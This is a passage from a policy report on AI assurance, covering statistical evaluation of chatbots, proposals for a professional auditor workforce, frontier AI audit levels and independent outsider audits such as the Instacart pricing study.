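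The evaluator now asks the questions and scores the answers. Using the same instructions and settings for every chatbot makes comparison easier, but a prompt that suits one chatbot may hide what another can do. The International Network says that whether to do this should depend on the purpose of the test, but it insists that all chatbots be scored the same way.

A pharmacist could score each answer, but this is slow. A simple rule could compare any dose in the answer with the label, but might miss "take two, then two more if it still hurts". Another language model could score thousands of answers, but would make its own mistakes. The Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who decide to automate may start to favour properties that are easy for a machine to score.

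Human scorers have trouble too. In the uncalibrated part of NIST's pilot, annotators who reached the question of whether a chatbot had broken its rules answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741 (15 per cent). An evaluator has to decide whether to drop such cases, count them as failures or rewrite the question.

The fifth step is to state the uncertainty, which requires deciding what the score estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different sample of questions would have produced a different score. NIST analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and pointed out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy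 but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who cares about performance on new questions would then have no good reason to prefer the higher-scoring model.

Equal averages can also come from different behaviour. Several models averaged about 83 per cent on two of the tasks NIST examined, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. On the table questions, each model was more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, and most of the variation was between questions. On the logic questions, repeated attempts at the same question varied more. If the pharmacy's chatbot behaved as the models did on the table questions, engineers could find the questions it gets wrong and work on them. Erratic mistakes are harder to find, and testing each question only once may miss them. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate evaluation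 objective, because accuracy alone is not enough.

Finally, the evaluator should set the pass threshold before seeing the results. The pharmacy might tolerate one dangerous dose in 10,000 answers. Whether this is the right figure depends on how serious the harm is, whether a pharmacist checks the answers, and how often a human adviser makes the same mistake, so statistics alone cannot settle it. Keller and colleagues observe that many evaluations lack a human baseline of this kind. Setting a threshold may also involve trading one kind of error for another. When Resaro, the testing company, assessed software that picks out abnormal chest X-rays, a central question was how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer abnormalities.

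### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose the evaluator asks the chatbot 300 independent questions and it never recommends a dangerous dose. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the chatbot fails on each question with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* questions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

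(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 tests the bound is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. A chatbot that failed more often than this would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests.

The table shows what a clean run allows if customers ask a million questions a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible under the bound |
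|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The 10,000 dangerous answers a day in the first row is an upper bound. There may be none, but 300 tests are too few to rule out that many. To show that the chatbot meets the threshold of 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If a pharmacist takes two minutes to score each answer, that would take 1,000 hours, compared with ten hours for 300 tests. One failure among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the chatbot would miss the threshold.

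These figures assume perfect scoring and independent tests. If the scorer catches only half of the dangerous answers, the bound from 300 clean tests doubles to 2 per cent. If the 300 tests are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the chatbot answers every wording of a question the same way, the evaluator has only 30 independent tests and the bound is nearly 10 per cent.

Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose one customer in ten asks about a child, and the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in a fifth of its answers about children. If none of the 300 test questions is about a child, the chatbot could pass them all and still give 20,000 dangerous answers a day, twice the apparent upper bound. Another 30,000 tests on adult doses would lower that apparent bound without finding the fault.

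NIST's pilot suggests how much test conditions can affect a risk score. On a scale with a maximum of 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, one meal-planning chatbot scored 6.30 with scripted prompts, 3.39 when people tried to make it break its rules, and 2.80 when people used it to plan their own meals. The script had only eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The overall score was also 6.30, the highest of the three, whereas an average would have been about 4.2. A regulator worried about the worst case might prefer the highest score, while a shop interested in what its ordinary customers will experience might look at the lowest.

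### Two attempts to turn principles into numbers

In February 2026 the benchmark consortium MLCommons announced its AILuminate Global Assurance Program. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm are among the backers. MLCommons wants the programme to supply the metrics that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out.

Under the plan, developers would run private benchmarks before releasing a model, using practice tests to guide their changes and official tests to get verified results. MLCommons would turn the results into a risk label that executives and buyers could understand without technical training. It also wants to adapt the benchmarks to different languages, regions and industries.

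Such a label would let buyers compare models quickly. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but practice tests could still help them tune it to the official test's style. The label would also cover only the model, not a deployed system such as the pharmacy's chatbot. Google and Microsoft sell the kind of models the programme would grade, so outsiders have reason to ask who sets the boundaries between risk levels.

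Resaro instead starts from the deployed system. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, its May 2026 paper, describes the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI), which typically uses about fifteen indicators chosen for each use. Each indicator has automated tests and a grade from A to E. ASQI gives no overall grade, because combining the grades could let a high one for accuracy hide a low one for security. The customer decides which grades are good enough.

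One customer, the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, wanted a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about crime statistics a few weeks before a state election. Resaro tested it on twelve indicators, including factual accuracy, bias and resistance to prompt injection. The minister received the grades, and officials could look at individual prompts to see where the chatbot reached its limits and whether those cases mattered. The minister decided to launch the chatbot.

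A second case shows the benefit of measuring parts of a system separately. A legal research tool searched a library of cases and statutes, then wrote an answer from what it found. Resaro measured correctness as the share of claims in a reference answer that also appeared in the tool's answer. It measured faithfulness as the share of the tool's claims that its retrieved sources supported. Suppose the reference answer makes five claims and the tool makes four. If the sources support all four but only two match the reference, faithfulness is 100 per cent and correctness is 40 per cent. Resaro found that the real tool had high faithfulness but often failed to retrieve the most relevant sources, so its engineers knew to work on the search.

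These cases are useful illustrations but weak evidence that the method works in general. Resaro designed the index, ran the tests on its own platform and describes the results without scores. It reports that the German chatbot has since performed "in line with expectations", but gives no failure rate. The index is on its way to becoming a standard at ETSI, a European standards organisation, which could make it easier for other firms to try the method and compare results. Comparisons will be limited, however, because an A for a crime-statistics chatbot and an A for a legal tool rest on different indicators. Every indicator also needs an automated test, so Resaro's customers should take seriously the International Network's warning about favouring what machines can score.

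### Whether to wait for better instruments

Critics object that waiting for good measurement means waiting indefinitely, while the pharmacy still has to decide whether to launch. Keller and colleagues list 21 open questions, including how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. NPL concedes that its emphasis on rigour can make rapid development difficult and that measurement institutes lack the money and staff of large technology companies. By the time an institute has validated a benchmark, the leading models may all score near the top, so it no longer distinguishes them.

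Measurement scientists can reply that even a rough measurement is useful if it comes with an honest statement of its uncertainty. Three hundred clean tests might justify a trial with 1,000 questions a day, in which a pharmacist reads every answer before the customer does, though not a million unsupervised answers a day. Under the 1 per cent bound, the pharmacist would have to catch at most about ten dangerous answers a day. After a month the trial would have produced 30,000 real questions, enough to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000 if there were no failures and neither the chatbot nor its customers had changed.

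A regulator could also require the upper bound on the failure rate, not just the observed rate, to fall below the threshold. A vendor that ran only 30 tests would then fail even with a perfect score, and would have a reason to run more. This seems a better response to weak measurement than refusing to assess the product or accepting a score reported without a margin of error.

The reply is much stronger for overdoses than for fairness. An error margin around a ratio of selection rates accounts for chance variation among applicants, but it doesn't show whether equal selection rates are the right meaning of fairness. A precise figure can do harm if it stops people looking further. Corporate Compliance Insights highlights a passage on this danger in NIST's August draft, which warns that a system optimised for a benchmark may not perform as well in the real world.

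Learning from real use also requires someone to keep measuring after launch. Researchers at NIST wrote in March 2026 of a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings, but Pratt reports that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service. NPL offers to develop methods and help test systems throughout their lives, but thinks that ongoing checks of whether AI systems meet requirements will probably fall to regulators and specialist organisations. It also admits that most measurement institutes lack in-house expertise on the social effects of AI and will need partners for that work.

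## The case for a qualified profession of paid assurers

Professional bodies, audit firms and the British government want to start by building a workforce to carry out ongoing checks of AI systems. They argue that skilled assurers can use their judgement while standards and metrics mature, and that only a paid market can train and employ enough of them.

An assurer's judgement can add to what a standard requires. An assurer who knows pharmacies would notice if none of the 300 questions used to test the pharmacy's chatbot was about a child, even if no standard told them to check.

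One argument for paid assurers is the number of people that audits would require. If 10,000 employers each needed a yearly audit of a hiring tool, and each audit took one person two weeks, this one kind of product would occupy about 435 auditors working 46 weeks a year. Universities and charities are unlikely to spare that many people every year, whereas firms that charge for audits can hire more staff as orders come in.

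The profession also does not have to start from nothing. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, points to ISAE 3000, the accountancy profession's international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. BABL AI thinks this standard already settles much of how an independent assurer should work, and that the hard part is deciding what to assess AI systems against. This second point gives considerable support to those who want to settle standards first.

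Resaro sees a tension between expert judgement and scale. An evaluation that experts design for one setting may be more valid, but it costs more and is harder to repeat or compare. Large companies can afford this but small ones typically can't, even though they are less able to absorb an AI failure. Training more assurers might lower the price, but each audit would still take skilled people weeks.

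### The British market and its four barriers

The most detailed plan for such a profession is the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It puts the British AI assurance market in 2024 at 524 companies, with an estimated 12,500 employees, or about 24 per company. Their gross value added, the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it, was about £1.01 billion. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, growing about 30 per cent a year, if Britain removes barriers to AI adoption.

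These figures are a poor measure of the supply of independent assurers. The government acknowledges that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap also cites a November 2024 government estimate of 161 British assurance firms, but does not explain how this relates to the 524.

According to the roadmap, four barriers hold back third-party assurance firms. One is that buyers can't judge the quality of the assurance they buy. People who assure AI can already earn certificates, but none come from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditor. The tools also vary in quality. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

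Firms also struggle to find staff who know machine learning, law, governance and standards. Clients withhold data and documents, sometimes to protect trade secrets and sometimes because nobody has told them what an assurer needs. Finally, assurers have few opportunities to do research alongside AI developers, so their methods lag behind the systems they assess. The government responded to this last problem with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund and planned to open the first round in spring 2026.

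### Certifying people, processes or firms

The government considered three ways to raise quality. In the case of the CV-screening tool, an auditor could earn a personal certificate in bias auditing, her firm could get a quality mark for its method of computing selection rates, or UKAS could accredit the whole firm.

| Route | Benefits | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | Clients can see who is qualified, and recruits get a career path | It needs courses, qualifications and an agreed scope for the profession |
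| Certify processes | Services become more consistent between firms, and global standards help exporters | It is slow and costly for small firms, and may fix methods that experts still dispute |
| Accredit firms | Firms gain credibility at home and abroad, and clients can look them up | Few standards exist to accredit firms against |

Experience in cyber security made the government wary of certifying processes. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many companies opted out because of the cost. AI assurers also tend to combine several processes to suit each client, so certifying one process would cover only part of their work.

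BSI already sells a service that tests algorithms and data sets, using ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias consistently. The government suggests that certification against ISO/IEC 24027 could build trust in future. But it is a technical report without requirements, so someone would have to write them before a certifier could check for compliance.

The government chose to start with people because it thought the market too immature for the other two routes. It also judged that setting up a regulated professional body at once might be premature, so it wants to begin with a code of ethics and an agreed list of skills, then move towards certification or registration. Certification typically involves training in a subject, while registration means an authority assesses someone's existing skills and experience against professional standards, as in dentistry and law. Auditors would probably come first,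 since auditing is more mature than most other assurance work.

This order makes sense while standards are scarce, but a personal certificate is limited evidence about any particular audit. The certificate shows that the auditor knows how to recognise duplicate applications, but her employer may have given her too little time to look for them, or she may have backed down when the client disputed her findings. Accreditors and process certifiers can check for both problems, so certifying people can replace their work only temporarily.

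The government's partners launched the AI Assurance Consortium in June 2026 to carry out the plan. BCS, the British professional body for IT, chairs it, and techUK, the technology trade association, leads its industry group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has three tasks for its first year, which runs until June 2027: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills for different assurance roles, and a map of the information that assurers need from clients.

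The members have interests of their own. Before it took the chair, BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered. It also offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI, and a skills framework that recognised its courses would help it sell them. TechUK represents companies that build and buy AI, and may want the list of information that clients hand over to be shorter than assurers would like.

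### What an AI auditor needs to know

A skills framework for AI auditors has to cover an unusual mixture of subjects. Working with the UK government, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that every auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, the relevant law and ethics, and the client's sector. Auditors also have to judge a system's effects on society, not only its technical compliance. Those who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

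Existing training doesn't teach this mixture of skills. The researchers found that assurance firms train auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Courses in data science, cyber security, internal audit and privacy teach some of the skills, but none offers a clear route into AI auditing. Britain's occupational standards, which describe what people in a job should be able to do, list the individual skills but not the combination an AI auditor needs.

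*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reported similar uncertainty among practitioners. The joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and the Center for Democracy & Technology drew on interviews with 15 people who worked on assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how they should apply it.

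The interviewees generally supported certifying assurers but disagreed about who should certify them, and some warned that certification might not make practice consistent enough to improve results. Some thought standards would give assurers a clear scope, while others had found that standards narrowed both the assessment and its outcome.

These doubts point to a real difficulty in designing the qualification, although fifteen interviews can't show how common the doubts are. A hospital would learn little from a general certificate about whether its holder understands X-ray software, but a separate certificate for each sector would split a small profession into very small ones. Groves and colleagues recommend modular tracks, in which a professional adds specialisms to skills that apply in every sector.

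They also define independence more strictly than the British government does. In their glossary, an assurer who has a contract with the client is a second party, and only an assurer without one is a third party. By that definition, much of the profession the government hopes to build would consist of second parties.

A profession can also punish its members. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* calls for regular checks of competence, public registers of members, complaints and whistleblower procedures, peer review, and published disciplinary outcomes. Assurers now risk losing only a client, but removal from the register, the most serious penalty, could also end their careers.

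The threat of losing registration deters an auditor only if someone is likely enough to discover bad work. Suppose a lenient report is worth £100,000 to an auditor because it keeps a client, and losing her registration would cost her £800,000 in future earnings. If she thought only about money, the threat would deter her once the chance of discovery exceeded one in eight. Clients seldom complain about leniency, so somebody else has to read the files. The Partnership suggests that professional associations consider membership terms that give overseers access to client information. Clients who already hesitate to show their data to one assurer may resist this.

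### Four levels of frontier audit

The developers of the most capable AI models are harder to audit, because much of what an auditor needs to see is secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. An outside expert would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper's 48 authors include people from evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and from the insurer AIUC, and some of their employers could gain work from the proposal.

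The Partnership on AI focuses mainly on the deployed system, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part but wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor might find a company's public chatbot well controlled but miss an internal tool with wider permissions. The company might also change a filter after the audit, combine individually safe components into an unsafe system, or protect its public product but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) open to theft.

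The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. In the table below, an API is the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude | What may go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system through an API, and a few internal documents | Tests of this system found no glaring problems | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
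| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Key systems with safeguards removed, internal records, and staff in several departments | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | There are no major undisclosed training runs or significant safety gaps | Tampering with the monitoring itself, and collusion between several parties |
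| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company's claims hold even if it is trying to deceive | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a developer secretly removes a safety filter for one large customer. At AAL-1, the auditor tests the standard product, so she would not find out. At AAL-2, she might find out if her sample included that customer's version. At AAL-3, she can see every deployment, so she should notice unless the company has interfered with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to detect the removal even with such interference. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties.

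Sampling explains much of the gap between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations to check that staff ran them as described. If the company ran 200 evaluations and misreported four, an auditor who repeated 20 at random would have about a 35 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four. She would have to repeat 105, more than half, to have a 95 per cent chance. Her chances are lower if the company can guess which evaluations she will choose.

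In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 then achievable and said some recent assessments had reached it. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in agreed methods and ways to protect trade secrets. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both dates. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

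An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company tells her at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under the rules of some other fields. Better training alone would not raise the assurance level, because AAL-3 and AAL-4 need tools that can account for all of a company's computing power and prove that nobody has altered the logs. At those levels, the people who put measurement first have the stronger case, because auditors lack technology as much as skill.

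### Who audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The United States created the PCAOB after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Enron's auditors were already licensed accountants, which is a reason not to rely on qualifications alone.

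An equivalent body for AI would be a non-profit that sets standards for frontier auditors, inspects their work and can revoke their accreditation. Government would have the final say on its standards, which would give them legitimacy, but the body could pay more than government salaries to compete with AI companies for experts. To test an audit, it could give a second auditor the same access and check whether they reached the same conclusion. This would detect lenient work much better than waiting for complaints, but would add considerable cost.

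The industry could capture such a body by supplying its experts and influencing its rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, and its funding to come from several sources. They also suggest that several governments appoint board members, so that no single government controls the body. Creating a body with these powers would take legislation and time. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on the quality of audits.

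They would also set up an accreditation programme with a basic tier in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialisms such as cyber security or biosecurity. A lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit and bring in specialists as subcontractors. Academic researchers could train further and do paid audit work, which would make the commercial profession less distinct from independent research.

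### Laws and pledges that create demand

Some American lawmakers have begun to create demand for qualified auditors. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, which leaves auditors little more than a year to prepare.

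Fathom and others have proposed a more ambitious arrangement built on independent verification organisations. Legislators would set a level of risk that AI companies must stay below. Private organisations would be licensed to work out how companies could do this and to check that they did. This would spare government from writing technical rules that soon go out of date.

Some proposals would also protect developers from certain lawsuits if they submit to audits. This could create demand for audits quickly, but a developer that wanted only the legal protection would look for the easiest auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. They prefer to start by requiring audits of AI that governments buy for high-stakes uses such as health and defence.

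The most prominent promise came from the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

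The accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor, an omission that Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, criticised in Fortune. She added in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule favouring accredited firms. But the four levels support her point, because a three-week test through an API and a multi-year investigation with access to everything could both satisfy the accord.

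Another gap in the wording is that the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company intends to review one in every thousand suspicious requests and does so, the auditor can report that the control works. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to draw up safety standards, so they may write the criteria they are audited against.

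Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) described the text as deliberately light-touch in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". A company that skipped the outside audit would risk embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

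Frontier audits would not sustain a large profession even if every company kept its word. If all six signatories bought a $1 million AAL-2 audit each year, they would spend $6 million, which is tiny compared with the British market of £1.01 billion. The tens of thousands of jobs that supporters hope for would have to come from ordinary buyers of AI, such as the employer with the CV tool, and the accord contains no commitments for these buyers.

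### Weak demand and unsettled liability

Ordinary buyers have shown limited interest in outside assurance so far. Pratt attributes this to unclear regulatory expectations, little awareness of what assurers offer or of the risks from new systems, and fear of exposing trade secrets. When the organisers of the Glasgow workshop asked which remedies looked most promising, 46 per cent of the 76 people who answered chose legislation, and 41 per cent chose greater transparency through public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems.

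techUK is more optimistic. It says that organisations in defence, finance, health and other regulated sectors increasingly ask for independent verification, that investors want evidence of assurance, and that insurers take it into account. These buyers may well be more interested than the wider market, because they already answer to regulators. But techUK also says that the profession needed to serve them credibly does not yet exist.

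This leaves supporters of a paid profession with a circular problem. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* predicts that demand will grow as the quality of assurers improves, but firms need paying clients before they can afford to train better assurers. The British plan tries to solve this by improving credentials, while the Glasgow respondents would prefer to use legislation. The Partnership's analysis gives more support to legislation, since it identifies regulation, liability and market expectations as what drives demand. Credentials make it easier for a company to choose an auditor, but they don't give it a reason to hire one if nobody expects an audit.

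Insurance might give companies a reason to hire assurers. An insurer could charge less to cover a system that had passed an audit, as it might for a building with sprinklers. The Partnership thinks insurance will eventually increase the use of assurers, but that the assurance sector has to develop further first, because insurers can't set a premium based on an audit until they know what the audit is worth. It also expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability. A company that sees little chance of losing a lawsuit over its AI will pay little to insure against one, and its insurer will have little reason to insist on an audit.

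Unsettled liability affects auditors too. Brundage and colleagues point out that most auditors have far less money than AI developers and might face claims out of proportion to their fees. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million for a frontier audit, and a failure she missed could lead to $500 million in damages. With a one in 500 chance of having to pay, her expected loss would equal her whole fee, even before expenses. The developer could also sue her if an honest but critical report lowered its share price. A sensible auditor might turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit.

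Partnership on AI suggests that professional bodies require members to carry indemnity insurance once the insurance market is mature enough to offer it. Brundage and colleagues favour a limited "safe harbour", a rule that protects auditors from certain legal claims if they act in good faith. They would protect only auditors who follow established best practice, because full immunity would remove a reason to be careful and could leave an injured person with nobody to sue if the developer were also shielded. They acknowledge that frontier AI does not yet have generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough for a court to judge whether an auditor has followed best practice.

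## The case for assurers with no paying client

Academics, journalists and civil society groups often assess AI systems without a contract from the companies that make or use them, so they don't risk losing a client when they publish unfavorable findings. Their supporters argue that these assessors ask questions no client would pay for and find harms that no standard lists.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Outsider Oversight* that assurers with no paying client made some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, which led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of systems. They complain that most laws and bills on AI auditing focus on audits that companies commission, pay for and control.

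One example is HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. ORCAA reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. ORCAA may have done this limited audit well, but HireVue controlled its scope.

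Companies also tend to ask about their customers' concerns. A firm that sells predictive software to the police attends to what the police want, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may have different concerns. An outside assurer can start with those residents' concerns. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

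Some of the best evidence that payment arrangements affect audits comes from environmental auditing. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the firm under audit did. The trial is a good reason for assurers not to be paid by the firms they assess, but it doesn't show that unpaid outsiders would do better work, because both groups of auditors earned fees.

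### How outsiders work without permission

An outsider can learn a good deal about a system from its behaviour without seeing its code. One method is to send it pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, such as invented CVs. If the results keep differing when the researcher repeats the test, that detail is probably the reason.

This works less well when a system shows each user something different, because a researcher's own account reveals only one version. Researchers then ask users to donate data, for example by sending screenshots or installing software that records what a platform shows them.

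Crowdsourced testing brings in people who know things the researcher doesn't. The Indian group Tattle Civic Tech asked native Hindi speakers, including social workers, journalists and members of affected communities, to write test prompts about hate speech and sex-related crimes. According to Dias's policy brief for the Partnership on AI, *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, they adapted MLCommons' safety benchmarks, produced more than 1,000 prompts, and identified where the benchmarks did not suit India.

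Other outsiders begin with public records and complaints. A New York law requires the police to disclose the surveillance technology they use, which gives investigators a list of places to look. Raji and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes in which complaints predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to their city about street conditions, so an investigator who follows complaints may overlook the people with the worst problems.

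### Five prices for a dozen eggs

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought Eversight in 2022 and used its AI technology to experiment with prices. It advertised the service to retailers as a way to increase sales and margins and mentioned that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment. Neither Instacart nor the retailers had much reason to commission an audit on the shoppers' behalf.

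In September 2025 the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union did the work without a commission. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) explains their method. In four of the five tests, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store, and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time. The researchers set up the orders so that delivery to different homes would not affect the prices. The volunteers took screenshots and left without buying anything. In the remaining test, volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., to rule out differences in location.

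The researchers could use data from 193 of the 437 people who sent in prices. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price.

| | Different prices | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen eggs, Safeway, Washington, D.C. | 5 | $3.99 | $4.79 | 20% |
| Corn flakes, Safeway, Washington, D.C. | 3 | $2.99 | $3.69 | 23% |
| Whole basket, Safeway, Seattle | 3 | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8% |
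| Whole basket, Target, North Canton, Ohio | 5 | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7% |

A test like this needs many volunteers. If a company showed a higher price to one shopper in ten, a group of five would have only a 41 per cent chance of including someone who saw it. With 45 volunteers, about the average for the online tests, the chance would be 99 per cent.

The researchers had much better evidence that prices differed than they had about the cause. They compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, and found no statistically meaningful differences in the prices these groups saw. But the sample was small and did not represent the American population, so they could have missed a modest effect. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random.

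If that is right, the groups' most quoted figure, a cost swing of about $1,200 a year for a family of four, needs careful interpretation. They multiplied a yearly grocery bill of $17,424 by the average gap in basket totals, about 7 per cent. The result is the difference between a family that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart chose prices afresh for each order, most families' gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

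Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025 (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). The audit was probably not the only cause. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) also mentions action in Congress and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law.

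Instacart declined to say how many customers the tests had affected, and the three groups had no power to make it answer. The FTC can ask a federal court to compel a response. In October 2026 it ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026). The companies have 45 days to respond. The orders are part of a market study, not a finding that any company broke the law.

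### A harm that the official test had missed

In an older case, an outside audit influenced both a public test and a standard. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. NIST had tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

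Raji and colleagues add that *Gender Shades* directly informed a standard on facial analysis from the IEEE, an engineers' association. They may overstate the audit's influence, because the Algorithmic Justice League, which they credit with the audit, supported their paper. Still, the case weakens the argument for settling standards before assessment begins, because the people writing this standard learned what to include from an assessment.

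### What companies can refuse

Testing an AI model properly often means trying to make it misbehave, which the developer's terms of service may forbid. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* gives the example of jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. A researcher who does this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess a threat to national security could lose her account or face legal action. Companies wrote these rules to stop misuse, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the rules also discourage good-faith testing and publication.

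Some companies have taken or threatened legal action against outside groups that scrutinize them. By 2022, Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertisements, Instagram had threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI had subpoenaed civil society watchdogs.

Other developers give researchers access, but on the company's terms. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) judged these voluntary schemes often insufficient for research in the public interest. Under one Anthropic scheme, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), safety researchers typically received $1,000 in free API credits but were still bound by the company's standard usage policies. Such credits don't pay for much large-scale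 testing. When Stanford researchers ran a broad set of tests on 30 language models, access to the closed models alone cost $38,001, according to Dias.

Outsiders without access have to rely on what companies publish. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Some of the fall may be because the index added indicators and companies, including xAI and DeepSeek.

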